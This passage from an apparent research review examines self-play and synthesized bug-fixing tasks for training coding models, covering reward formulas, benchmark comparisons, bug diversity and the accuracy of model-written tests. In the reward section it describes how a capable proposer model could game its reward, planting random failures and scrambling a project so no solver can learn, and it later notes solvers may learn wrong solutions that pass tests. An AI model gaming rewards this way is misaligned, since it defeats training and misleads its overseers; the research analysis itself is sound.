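The fifth condition is close to the rule that SWE-smith uses, and most of the others ensure that the proposer's scripts work. To check the seventh, Wei and colleagues introduce inverse mutation testing. Ordinary mutation testing measures the quality of tests by making small random changes to a program and counting how many the tests detect. The inverse method uses the existing tests to examine the bug. The system restores each broken file in turn, leaving the others broken, and runs the original tests. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the system rejects the bug.

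Suppose the proposer breaks `parse_duration` in one file and a function that prints durations in another. Restoring the first file should fix the test for "1h30m", and restoring the second should fix a test of the printed text. If the proposer had also made a pointless change to a third file to reach the minimum number of files, restoring that file would fix no test, and the system would reject the bug.

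The check can reject valid bugs. If every failing test depends on two broken files, restoring either file alone fixes none of the tests, so the system rejects the bug. The training tasks therefore include fewer faults that need coordinated repairs, which are common in difficult software work.

### Failed repairs as new bugs

When a solver fails, the system can turn the solver's attempt into another task. It applies the failed patch to the broken code and gives the solver the result as a new starting point, with the same tests. For example, if a solver rebuilt `parse_duration` so that it handled hours and minutes but dropped seconds, the next attempt would start from that version.

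Wei and colleagues call tasks built from the solver's own recent mistakes higher-order bugs. A programmer is more likely to leave a half-correct function than missing code, so these tasks should look more natural than the original deletions. They also reflect the solver's current weaknesses. The system makes only one such task from each chain of attempts, since further rounds would be more likely to duplicate existing bugs.

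### What the proposer earns

The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The proposer's reward depends on the solve rate s, which the system usually measures over eight attempts:

- −1 if the bug fails any of the checks
- −0.8 if s is 0 or 1
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

The proposer therefore earns 0.55 when s is 0.25, 0.10 when it is 0.5, and −0.35 when it is 0.75. This seems to favor bugs that the solver almost never fixes. But a very hard bug is likely to defeat all eight attempts, and the reward then falls to −0.8. If each attempt has a true probability p of success, all eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸, and the proposer can expect to earn

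expected reward = 1 − 1.8p − 1.8(1 − p)⁸.

| True solve rate | Probability that all eight attempts fail | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | −0.28 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | Under 0.01% | −0.35 |

Very hard tasks stop paying, and the best true solve rate for the proposer is about 0.26.

This formula does not account for whether the solver learns anything useful. Wei and colleagues point out that a capable enough proposer could write code that fails at random with the right probability, then scramble the project so that no solver could find the fault. The proposer would keep getting the maximum reward while the solver learned nothing. Requiring the same result on repeated runs would not prevent this, because the outcome could depend on the exact text of the solver's code instead of on chance.

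A less extreme proposer could stick to one narrow kind of bug and adjust its difficulty, for example by chaining more such bugs together as the solver improves. The researchers treat these strategies as theoretical. They advise basing the tasks on many real projects, keeping the proposer close to its original instructions, and stopping before it discovers such strategies.

### The comparison with human data

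Wei and colleagues compared self-play with human data by training two copies of Code World Model, an open coding model from Meta, starting from a version that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. Both copies used identical environment images and training settings. One trained on issues that people had written or curated, with the matching tests, while the other had only the environments and made its own tasks.

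Self-play raised the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the self-play model scored higher on both benchmarks than the copy trained on human data. The benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play model had not seen in its training tasks, so its skill carried over to a different kind of request.

The size of the lead over human data is less clear. The paper shows scores for the copy trained on human data only as curves on a chart, without stating the final gap. It gives a standard error of about two points for comparisons on SWE-bench Verified, so a small lead at any one point in training could be noise. A lead that lasts throughout the run is somewhat stronger evidence, but its successive scores are not independent.

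The two copies also received different descriptions. The human-data solver worked from issues, which can leave out things that the tests require. The self-play solver saw the tests, so it was much less likely to lose the reward over an unstated requirement. Some of its advantage may come from these clearer instructions rather than from better bugs. A run that showed the original tests to the human-data solver would have separated the two effects.

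Self-play also relied on human work, since people had written the projects and their tests.

### Better tasks, adaptation or practice at proposing

Wei and colleagues ran three further sets of experiments that help explain the gains, using the average score over both benchmarks.

One set of experiments varied the instructions for making bugs. All three versions improved the model, but direct requests for bugs produced trivial edits and the smallest gain. Deleting code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of earlier changes worked best.

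Another experiment trained the model only on repairs, using valid and solvable bugs saved from earlier self-play runs, and the model did worse than with live self-play. Poor tasks probably don't explain the difference, because the saved bugs came from the same process. But the experiment changed two things at once, since the tasks no longer adapted as the solver improved and the model no longer trained on proposing them.

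The model's score fell after training only on proposing tasks, even though practice at proposing could plausibly help, since the proposer has to run the tests and understand which code they exercise. The missing experiment would have the current model keep making fresh tasks without training it as a proposer.

Zhao and colleagues used their Python puzzles to test how much a model gains from being trained to propose tasks as well as solve them. Full self-play raised a 7-billion-parameter model's overall score from 39.8% to 46.8%. Without training on proposing, the model still reached 45.4%, keeping four-fifths of the gain. If the same holds for repositories, most of the benefit comes from solving fresh tasks rather than learning to propose them.

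In the last set of experiments, Wei and colleagues replaced the solve-rate reward with one that the proposer earned for any valid bug, however hard, and the results were almost the same. They suspect that a single noisy number gives the proposer too little information about what made a bug hard. Since the solve-rate formula contributed almost nothing, any useful adaptation must have come from something else, such as the higher-order bugs.

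Giving the proposer more detailed feedback may work better. In *Socratic-SWE* (Xiao, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a model summarizes the solver's past attempts as notes on its recurring mistakes and successful methods, and the proposer uses these notes to design new tasks. After three rounds, a 9-billion-parameter model scored 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the notes and 46.2% without them.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied adaptation in task selection, using a stronger teacher model to identify tasks that the student could learn from. In one round, updating the selection after the student had imitated the teacher gave a score of 30.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 28.7% for keeping the old selection. In the next round the scores were 31.7% and 31.0%. The standard deviations were 1.1 to 1.3 points, so these results favor updating the selection but are not conclusive.

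A steady supply of new, substantial bugs is the best-supported explanation for the gains over the starting model. Adaptation probably also helps when it uses more than a solve rate. Neither finding explains the lead over human data, because none of these experiments changed the human tasks or their descriptions.

### Two reimplementations

Both of these 2026 papers also include their own versions of Self-play SWE-RL as a baseline, and both report smaller gains than the original.

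| | Wei and colleagues | Xiao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Code World Model, 32 billion parameters | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Qwen3-Coder, 30 billion |
| Gain on SWE-bench Verified | 10.4 points | 4.4 points | – |
| Gain on SWE-Bench Pro | 7.8 points | 3.4 points | 1.4 points |

In the version by Xiao and colleagues, the model rose from 42.6% to 47.0% on SWE-bench Verified over three rounds of 12,000 tasks each. Two more rounds raised it only to 48.0%. They attribute this plateau to the fixed pool of projects, which offered fewer and fewer new problems. Their adaptation of Absolute Zero to software repair peaked at 45.0% in the second round and slipped to 44.4% in the third.

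Liang and colleagues started from only 101 real issues, and their self-play model rose from 27.7% to 29.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a gain of about one standard deviation. Training the same starting model to imitate a stronger one on a fixed set of more than 6,500 SWE-smith tasks did slightly better, reaching 30.8%. On the terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, the self-play model did better, scoring 13.1% compared with 9.8% for the imitator and 11.0% before training.

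These smaller gains do not refute the original result. Both papers present competing methods, so the researchers had less reason to tune this one. Their starting models had probably already been through reinforcement learning, which would leave less room for improvement. But neither paper repeats the comparison with human data, so the claim that self-play beats human data still depends on one experiment.

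Liang and colleagues also examined why their model learned so little from self-play, using 63 generated tasks with four attempts each. All four attempts failed on 47 tasks and all four succeeded on three, so 79% of the tasks gave no mix of successes and failures for reinforcement learning to compare. If the model had a 25% chance of solving each task on each attempt, all four attempts would have failed on only about a third of the tasks. Most of the tasks were evidently much harder than that for this model. The teacher solved 17 of the 47 at least once in four attempts, so those were solvable. The other 30 may have been faulty or too hard for the teacher as well.

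### Narrowing variety

The 13 useful tasks in that sample came from only a few of the original issues, although the researchers had drawn equally on four programming languages. So even when self-play generates a wide range of tasks, the model can end up learning from only a narrow part of it. Wei and colleagues do not measure how varied their bugs remained, but they acknowledge that their system cannot directly control where the proposer puts a bug and may produce duplicates.

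The clearest evidence about code comes from *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (Choi, Kaya and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to break and repair single Python functions, then tested it on 127 programming problems, each with four broken solutions from different sources. People created one by inserting a bug and another by editing a model's faulty program. The other two were failed attempts at the problem by two models.

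Self-play at first made the model better at fixing bugs. Later in training, it kept improving on the bugs it had created but got worse at fixing the bugs used to evaluate it, especially those that people had written or edited. The bugs it proposed had gradually become difficult and unrealistic, because a test can show that a change breaks something but not that anyone would make that mistake.

Choi and colleagues reduced this drift with 900 reference bugs from the same four sources. They mixed these into the solver's training and gave the proposer extra reward for bugs that resembled them. The average repair rate was 25.8% before training, 29.1% after ordinary self-play, and 36.1% with the reference bugs. Most of the improvement was on the two models' mistakes. On bugs that people had inserted, the rate rose only from 63.7% to 65.0%, a gain of about two problems. The reference bugs also gave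 the model practice on the same kinds of bugs as in the test, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on unfamiliar ones.

Similar narrowing occurs outside coding. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied R-Zero, a self-play system for mathematics and general reasoning that penalizes questions with similar wording in the same batch. The penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety, but the questions increasingly repeated the same underlying problems. For example, a puzzle about chickens and rabbits might return as one about cars and wheels. R-Zero usually stopped improving after about three rounds and then declined. Part of that decline may instead come from R-Zero treating the solver's most common answer as correct, with no interpreter to check it. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that variety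 stagnates early in this kind of training and that standard measures of wording do not detect it.

Li and colleagues had a model translate each question into a short program, to compare questions by solution method instead of wording. They also penalized questions that resembled those from earlier rounds. With these changes, a 4-billion-parameter model kept improving for five rounds and averaged 52.6% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for R-Zero.

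For software, drawing on more real projects is a more direct remedy, though the evidence for it is modest. When Wei and colleagues restricted self-play to the 23 projects in their two benchmarks, the model did no better than after training on a larger number of other projects, even though it had practiced on the code used in the test. When Liang and colleagues increased their starting issues from 101 to 1,000, their teacher-guided system's best score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 32.0% to 33.3%, but its score on terminal tasks fell from 17.5% to 16.1%.

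## Difficulty and diversity measured against human-built tasks

Researchers measure the difficulty of a coding task by estimating how long a person would take to do it or by counting how often an agent passes. The two measures can give conflicting results for synthesized tasks. The most common kind of SWE-smith task is easier than the average SWE-bench Verified task by estimated time, but four recent models failed tasks of that kind more often.

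### Estimating the time a person would need

Yang and colleagues trained a language model to rate the difficulty of a repair task from its description and reference solution. They used data from OpenAI's review of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, in which developers estimated how long each fix would take. The model assigns one of three labels: under 15 minutes (1 point), 15 minutes to an hour (5 points) or more than an hour (9 points). On tasks held back from training, its label was correct 75.3% of the time and never off by more than one level. Always choosing the middle label would have been correct about 54% of the time.

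| Set of tasks | Mean difficulty | Rated over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 5.62 | 28% |
| SWE-bench | 5.01 | 19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 3.96 | 9% |
| SWE-smith, combined bugs | 5.72 | 23% |
| SWE-smith, rewritten functions | 5.27 | 14% |
| SWE-smith, undone past changes | 4.88 | 18% |
| SWE-smith, altered syntax trees | 3.60 | 2% |
| SWE-smith, modified functions | 3.30 | 2% |

The text of the SWE-smith paper gives the dataset's difficulty as 5.27 to 5.72 and calls this comparable to SWE-bench and SWE-Gym. But that range covers only the rewritten functions and combined bugs, which make up 28% of the dataset. Weighting all five methods by their number of tasks gives a mean of about 4.1, which is close to SWE-bench Verified but well below the full SWE-bench.

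The rating model was trained on bug reports and fixes written by people, but Yang and colleagues did not compare its ratings of synthesized tasks with people's ratings. It may overrate the difficulty of rewritten functions, because the solution it is given replaces the whole function even if the fault is in one line. Still, solve rates roughly support the ratings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 51% of the rewritten functions, 56% of the undone changes and 75% of the altered syntax trees. For modified functions, the paper reports 80% in one table and 61% in another.

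### Hard tasks as training data

To find out whether harder tasks make better training data, Yang and colleagues had the teacher model attempt 1,000 tasks at each level of difficulty. It solved 58.6% of the easy tasks, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. They made four training sets of 500 trajectories each from the passing attempts, mixing neighboring levels to get mean difficulties of 2, 4, 6 and 8. Student models trained on these sets scored 12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%, respectively, on SWE-bench Verified.

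These scores show no trend, and the widest gap, 14 tasks out of 500, could easily be chance. Hard tasks therefore brought no measurable benefit in this experiment, even though collecting 500 passing trajectories at the teacher's solve rates takes about 2,900 attempts on hard tasks and 850 on easy ones.

The result may not carry over to reinforcement learning, where a task is useless if the model always or never solves it. Very easy tasks can also be a problem in fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues found that student models did worse when the training data repeated tasks that the teacher solved many times, so they capped their final dataset at three trajectories per task.

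Sonwane and colleagues looked separately at 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that people had estimated would take more than an hour. The student with extra training on feature bugs solved 14.1% of them, and the student with extra training on SWE-smith's easier bugs solved 15.6%. The difference is less than one task, so practice on harder bugs gave no clear advantage even on hard problems.

### Learning to insert bugs from real fixes

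*SWE-at-Scale* describes the most direct attempt to make synthesized bugs resemble real ones. It reverses real bug fixes, so that each one turns correct code into faulty code, and trains a model to make similar changes elsewhere. Suppose a programmer fixed a function that read only the first item in a list. The model could learn from the reversed fix to make a loop stop after the first item, and then break `parse_duration` in the same way.

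The researchers started with more than 134,000 fixes from four collections, including SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench. They removed changes that mostly affected formatting, comments or imports, along with every fix from a project in SWE-bench Verified. They then sampled the rest to balance the kinds of bugs and the projects, and inspected the selected patches by hand. This left 13,407 reversed fixes from 688 projects.

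They used these to train two versions of an open model with 9 billion parameters. The first reads a correct file, chooses where to break it, and writes the patch. The second, SWE-at-Scale+, describes a change in words, and another model edits the code. The instructions present the change as an ordinary edit so that the editing model doesn't default to the kinds of bugs it usually writes.

The remaining steps, including the test filter and the model-written bug report, follow SWE-smith. People therefore wrote the projects, the tests and the fixes that the model learned from, and models wrote the new bugs and their descriptions.

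To compare methods, the researchers had each one introduce bugs into the files that the real fixes in SWE-bench Verified had changed, with up to five tries per task. They rejected trivial bugs, such as a function body replaced by a placeholder. SWE-at-Scale+ produced an acceptable bug for 94.0% of the starting points, compared with 72.6% for the first version and 72.2% for the best version of SWE-smith's rewriting method.

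The first version used about 17,000 tokens per task, compared with 4,000 to 10,000 for modifying functions, 35,000 to 63,000 for rewriting them, and 2.3 million for BugPilot's method of adding features. The bugs were fairly large, averaging 19 changed lines, compared with 14 in SWE-bench Verified.

Three software engineers with at least three years' experience then compared synthesized bugs with real ones from SWE-bench Verified. They saw the description and patch for each bug in a pair and judged which bug they would be more likely to meet in real development. By majority vote, they chose the synthesized bug in 61.2% of pairs for SWE-at-Scale+, 55.9% for the first version and 51.8% for the best rewriting method. They chose bugs made by modifying functions considerably less often.

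A score of 50% would mean the engineers had no preference. A score above 50% probably means that the synthesized bugs looked more typical than the real ones, or that their descriptions were easier to follow than reports written by users with unusual problems. The paper does not give the number of pairs or how often the engineers agreed. The result is good evidence that the synthesized bugs look plausible, but it doesn't show that they occur in the same proportions as real bugs or need the same skills to fix.

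### Pass rates on synthesized and human-built tasks

The researchers ran four models on all the tasks with the same agent software and averaged three runs. No model attempted a task whose description it had written. The ranges in the table cover bugs written by three models.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (harvested) | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
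| DeepSWE benchmark (human-authored) | 54.4% | 24.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |
| Modified functions | 75–80% | 36–56% | 52–59% | 64–67% |
| Rewritten functions | 61–71% | 25–39% | 45–48% | 56–73% |
| Added features | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |

(The percentages for added features suggest that this set had only 29 tasks.)

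All four models had lower pass rates on every kind of synthesized task than on SWE-bench Verified. The paper concludes that SWE-at-Scale's tasks approach the difficulty of the expert-written DeepSWE benchmark. If a lower pass rate simply meant a harder task, the paper could have claimed that the SWE-at-Scale+ tasks are harder than DeepSWE's, since every model had a lower pass rate on them.

But the same reasoning would imply that modified functions require more skill than the DeepSWE tasks, since GLM-5.3-Flash solved 52–59% of the modified functions and 63% of the DeepSWE tasks. That is hard to believe, because the modifications stay within the few functions or classes that a real fix touched, while the DeepSWE tasks are long jobs that experts designed to challenge strong agents. Something else must be lowering the pass rate on modified functions.

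Older results also differ by model. Sonwane and colleagues tested three models on SWE-smith's own tasks and on SWE-bench Verified, again using the same agent software throughout. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o each did about equally well on both sets. GPT-5 solved 77.5% of the SWE-smith tasks and 65.7% of SWE-bench Verified, so the synthesized tasks were easier for that model.

Which synthesized tasks are harder can depend on the solver. GPT-4o solved 13.4% of BugPilot's requested bugs and 18.5% of its feature bugs, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 both solved a larger share of the requested bugs. A developer who wants tasks of a certain difficulty therefore has to measure it with the model being trained.

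### Other reasons for a low pass rate

Unclear descriptions, overly strict tests and the models' familiarity with public SWE-bench fixes could each partly explain why agents solve fewer synthesized tasks. *SWE-at-Scale* tests none of these explanations. It notes that all four models show the same pattern, but this doesn't rule out faulty tasks, because a missing requirement would make every model fail.

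How a task is described can greatly change its pass rate. *SWE-sweep* (2026) presents a benchmark in which agents must find and fix bugs in a project without a report of each one. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.9% in this setting but fixed 75.3% of the bugs when its prompt included information from the original GitHub issues. The kind of description also strongly affected the teacher's solve rate in Yang and colleagues' experiment on SWE-smith tasks.

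The comparison with SWE-bench Verified is uneven in this respect, because developers screened that benchmark for clear descriptions and fair tests. Unscreened human-built tasks more often have unclear descriptions or unfair tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of SWE-bench. The inspection found that 10% lacked necessary information, such as the exact name of a function. SWE-at-Scale's description writer is given the code of only one failing test, and the human check was for trivial bugs, not for missing requirements.

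The tests are the project's own, so no model made them too strict, but they can still be too strict for a new task. For example, a test might require the exact wording of an error message. If the inserted bug removes that message and the task description doesn't quote it, a solver has to guess the wording. The paper doesn't state whether solvers could read the failing tests, as they can in SWE-smith. This would matter a great deal for such tasks, because the tests contain the wording.

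Faulty tasks probably don't explain the whole gap. If every sound SWE-at-Scale+ task were as easy as SWE-bench Verified, between 62% and 76% of the tasks would have to be unsolvable to produce the observed pass rates. That is at least twice the share of faulty tasks that audits found in SWE-Bench Pro. For modified functions, the unsolvable share would only have to be about 40% for GLM-5.3-Flash and 15% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

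Pass rates on human-built tasks can also be too high. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) cites two audits that found that many apparently solved SWE-bench tasks had leaked solutions or weak tests. Removing these tasks cut solve rates by more than half.

Models may also remember the fixes. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this by disguising the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Their system renames a project's files, classes and functions, changes the order of definitions, rewrites code near the bug without changing its behavior, and rewords the issue. With all these changes, the pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Renaming had the largest effect of any single change.

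The disguise might make a project harder to work with. To check, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.3% of them both with and without the disguise. This is only weak support for the memory explanation, because the model solved just 19 tasks, and a drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been four or five tasks.

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, instead removed tasks whose fixes a model had probably seen in training. They first tested whether the model could complete rare snippets from a project, then checked whether the fix was still in the project's code when the model's training data ended. Removing the suspect tasks from the SWE-bench Verified tasks that take one to four hours lowered the ten best submissions' solve rates by more than 20% of their original value. The drop shrank from 40%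 for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, so remembered fixes may matter less for newer models.

Familiarity therefore explains only part of the 53-to-60-point gap between SWE-bench Verified and SWE-at-Scale+. It can also make the synthesized tasks easier, because their bugs are in the same well-known projects and a model that has memorized the original code can restore it without diagnosing the bug. The DeepSWE benchmark has no public fixes that a model could have memorized.

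The baseline scores are also inconsistent between papers. On the original SWE-bench Verified, Chen and colleagues measured pass rates of 46.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 72.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, while *SWE-at-Scale* reports 69.6% and 91.8%. The two papers share several authors and report the same agent software, temperature and limit on actions. A newer version of the DeepSeek model might explain part of its difference, but neither paper explains why the scores differ by about 20 points.

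With the lower baselines, modified functions no longer look harder than SWE-bench Verified. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 75–80% of them, slightly more than its 72.8% on the benchmark, and GPT-5.4-mini's range includes its benchmark score of 46.8%. Both versions of SWE-at-Scale still have lower pass rates than the benchmark. Their tasks are probably harder for these models, but it is unclear by how much, and the comparison with expert-written tasks is not convincing. Reviewing a sample of failed attempts, as the auditors of SWE-Bench Pro did, would show how many were reasonable repairs.

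### Measuring the variety of bugs

A set of hard tasks is less useful if they all contain the same mistake. The researchers behind SWE-at-Scale measure variety with entropy, which depends on how many types of bug there are and how evenly the bugs are spread among them:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ,

where pₖ is the share of bugs that belong to type k. Suppose a model puts ten bugs into one file. If five are logic errors and five are caching errors, the entropy is 1 bit. If nine are logic errors and one is a caching error, it is 0.47 bits, and if all ten are the same type, it is 0. Four equally common types give 2 bits.

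The researchers calculated the entropy for each of 50 files and averaged the results to measure how many different ways a model finds to break the same code. With 200 samples per file, SWE-at-Scale reached 2.06 bits, equivalent to about four equally common types. Prompting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to modify functions reached 1.22 bits, or just over two types. SWE-at-Scale's usable patches were 88% unique, compared with 62% for the prompted model.

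Training on real fixes seems to have reduced repetition, but the comparison may not be entirely fair. In the main experiment, the prompted model could change only the functions or classes that the real fix had touched, while SWE-at-Scale could edit anywhere in the file. If the same limit applied here, part of the difference comes from SWE-at-Scale having more places to put a bug. Counting unique patches can also overstate variety, because changing `<` to `<=` and changing it to `>` on the same line would count as two.

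SWE-at-Scale concludes that variety keeps increasing with more sampling, because entropy rose from 0.58 bits with five samples per file to 2.06 bits with 200. More samples do find rarer bugs, but much of the rise is probably a measurement artifact. Only about half of the samples are usable, so five samples leave two or three bugs, and the entropy of three bugs cannot exceed 1.58 bits. With 200 samples, about 95 bugs per file are usable, so the estimate is much closer to the model's true range.

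The same problem affects the paper's advice on temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. With ten samples per file, entropy peaked at 1.17 bits at a temperature of 0.6 and fell to 0.71 at 1.0. But only 23% of the samples were usable at the highest temperature, which again left two or three bugs per file.

The paper gives no entropy figure for human-built tasks, and one would be hard to calculate because few files have dozens of recorded bugs. In its comparison of whole datasets, SWE-at-Scale's bugs are spread more evenly across types than SWE-smith's, but the researchers had balanced the types in their training data. Real bugs are uneven, and logic and interface errors remained the most common types even after balancing. Higher entropy can therefore make a dataset less like real development, though the extra practice on rare bugs may still be useful.

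### The number of projects

Variety also depends on how many projects the tasks come from. SWE-smith covers 128, compared with 12 in SWE-bench and 11 in SWE-Gym. Datasets can also cover many projects without synthesis. SWE-bench-extra, a harvested dataset, draws on about 2,000 but comes without ready-made environments. Even the small DeepSWE benchmark draws on 91.

Yang and colleagues tested how the number of projects affects training by taking 700 trajectories from each of four pools, which held 4, 25, 50 and 100 projects. They kept the kind of bug the same by using only tasks whose bugs were made by altering the syntax tree. The student's score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, so going from 50 projects to 100 would help about as much as going from 4 to 8. The evidence is only four points from one kind of bug, but *SWE-at-Scale* reports a similar pattern for the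 model that writes the bugs. When the researchers trained that model on 2,000 reversed fixes from more projects, up to 100, the entropy of its bugs increased.

Less variety can be better for a developer who cares about one project. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 700 trajectories from the mathematics library SymPy and tested it on 22 later SymPy tasks. It solved 21.2% of them, compared with 13.6% for a model trained on 700 trajectories from 100 projects. On other projects, it did only slightly worse than that model. The gain on SymPy is less than two tasks, but a larger model also improved with the same extra training, from 33.3% to 42.4%.

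## How accurate model-written tests and checkers are

Running a verifier on solutions already known to be correct or incorrect can show whether it is faulty, whereas solve rates can't distinguish a faulty verifier from a hard task. The best model-written tests for programming contest problems now agree with the official verdict almost every time, but on repository tasks even the best agents write tests that reject many correct patches.

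### How a contest verifier works

A programming contest entry is a program that reads an input and prints an output. The contest's judge runs it on hidden tests, with limits on time and memory. Codeforces, a large contest site, publishes the verdicts but shows only part of long tests, so researchers write their own tests and compare the results with the official verdicts.

*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write three kinds of program for each problem. An invented example problem gives up to 1,000 whole numbers and a target, and asks for any two of the numbers that add up to the target.

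- The **generator** makes the inputs. It lists every very short case, adds random and extreme ones, and builds long lists meant to make slow programs run out of time.
- The **input validator** rejects inputs that break the problem's rules, such as a list of 1,001 numbers. Without it, a correct program might crash on an input that it never had to handle.
- The **output checker** decides whether an answer is right. If two different pairs add up to the target, it has to accept both, so it can't just compare the answer with a stored one.

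The model writes three versions of the validator and tries them on 40 inputs that it also wrote. Ten of these are valid and 30 narrowly break a rule. The system keeps the version that classifies the most inputs correctly, and it chooses the checker in a similar way.

A reference solution supplies the expected outputs, so the model doesn't have to work them out itself. The error in the invented time-zone task occurred at that step.

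### From mutated inputs to 98.7% agreement

In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) made an early attempt to strengthen contest tests without using a language model. Their program changed existing inputs at random, for example by adding 1 to a number. They kept a new input only if 30 correct solutions all gave the same output for it. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests.

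These steps reduced the share of accepted solutions that were wrong from 62% to 4%. The estimate comes from a hand check of one of the model's accepted solutions for each of 50 problems. Another 42% of the accepted solutions gave the right answers but were too slow, so the tests still accepted many programs that a contest would reject.

Zhou and colleagues found that the tests in the resulting dataset, CodeContests, also rejected 46.3% of correct human solutions. Invalid inputs seem to be the main cause. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports that only 71% of the CodeContests tests satisfy the rules of their problems. The valid tests alone accepted 99% of the correct solutions to ordinary problems.

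Zhou and colleagues tested AutoCode on two sets of problems:

| | Recent Codeforces problems | Problems from earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of problems | 720 | 7,538 |
| Solutions per problem | 33, written by models | 26, written by people |
| Share of solutions that are correct | 25% | 50% |
| Model that wrote the tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
| Agreement with official verdicts | 98.7% | 91.1% |
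| False acceptance | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| False rejection | 1.2% | 14.1% |

The 98.7% figure is more relevant to training because models wrote the solutions and the problems were unfiltered. The two sets differ in too many ways to tell why the second result is worse. On the larger set, the best earlier tests agreed with the official verdicts 81.0% of the time.

AutoCode's mistakes are also concentrated in certain problems. For 85.6% of the problems in the recent set, its verdicts matched the official ones on all 33 solutions, so about one problem in seven had at least one wrong verdict.

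The best of those earlier tests came from He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*. Their pipeline makes inputs in four ways:

- A model writes ten small inputs directly.
- A model writes a program that produces random inputs within the problem's limits.
- If the answer falls into categories, such as yes and no, a model instead writes a separate program for each category.
- A model thinks of plausible wrong solutions and writes programs that produce inputs to defeat them.

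The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions. The pipeline keeps a set of outputs if two of these solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Generating the tests cost an average of $0.23 per problem in model use.

When the tests used only inputs that the model wrote directly, 42% of the accepted solutions from a 7-billion-parameter model were correct. This rose to 79% when the tests also used inputs generated by programs the model wrote. A model can easily write a program that prints 100,000 numbers in an awkward order, even though it can't reliably write out the list itself.

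### What experts and human solutions still add

*AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of 456 problems from leading contests, needed human-written tests to catch wrong solutions that its automatically generated tests missed, even though people had checked the validators. Its developers recruited 67 experienced contestants to write these extra tests. The final tests gave the right verdict on all of the more than 30,000 human solutions the team had collected. That result doesn't predict how the tests would do on new solutions, because the contestants wrote their tests with the collected ones in view.

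Models in 2025 were weak at finding the flaw in a particular program. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) gave people and models a faulty program and asked for a single input that would make it fail. Two experts succeeded 93.3% of the time on a sample of 20 problems, and the best model succeeded 43.8% of the time on the full set. When asked for 20 inputs that would catch as many wrong programs as possible, the experts caught 97.2% and the best model 95.7%. Writing more tests evidently let a model make up for its difficulty in targeting a specific flaw. These models are now old, so the gap on the single-input task has probably narrowed.

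The accuracy of contest tests also depends on having a trusted solution. *X-Coder* (2026) works without one, using the most common answer among several model-written solutions as the expected output. With eight solutions, 5.27% of the outputs were wrong. If such errors were independent, about two-thirds of tasks with 20 tests would contain at least one wrong test and reject correct solutions. The real share should be smaller, because errors probably cluster in the hardest problems.

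Zhou and colleagues tried another way to filter problems that a model invents. The model writes both a fast solution and a slow one that tries every possibility, and the system keeps the problem only if the two agree on every test. This removed 27% of the problems and raised the share of correct reference solutions from 86% to 94%. The check helps because the slow program is usually too simple to contain the same mistake as the fast one, but most software tasks have no equally simple second solution.

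### How often a reward goes to a wrong solution

The earlier example of a verifier with 10% error rates follows from a general formula. Let q be the share of attempts that are correct, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate. Out of all attempts, a share q(1 − r) is correct and passes, and a share (1 − q)a is wrong and passes. The share of passing attempts that are wrong is therefore

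wrong share = (1 − q)a / [(1 − q)a + q(1 − r)].

On the recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode accepted 1.3% of wrong attempts and rejected 1.2% of correct ones. If 20% of attempts are correct, wrong passes make up 1.04% of all attempts and correct passes make up 19.76%, so about 5% of passes are wrong. If only 2% of attempts are correct, those shares are 1.27% and 1.98%, and about 39% of passes are wrong.

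| Attempts that are correct | Wrong passes at AutoCode's rates on recent problems | Wrong passes at its rates on earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| 20% | 5.0% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.6% | 27.9% |
| 5% | 20.0% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 39.2% | 67.9% |

The calculation treats the official verdict as correct and assumes that both error rates are the same for every problem and solver. The second assumption is doubtful because harder problems usually have more special cases for the tests to miss, which would raise a just as q falls. The rates could also change during training if the model learns to write wrong solutions that pass.

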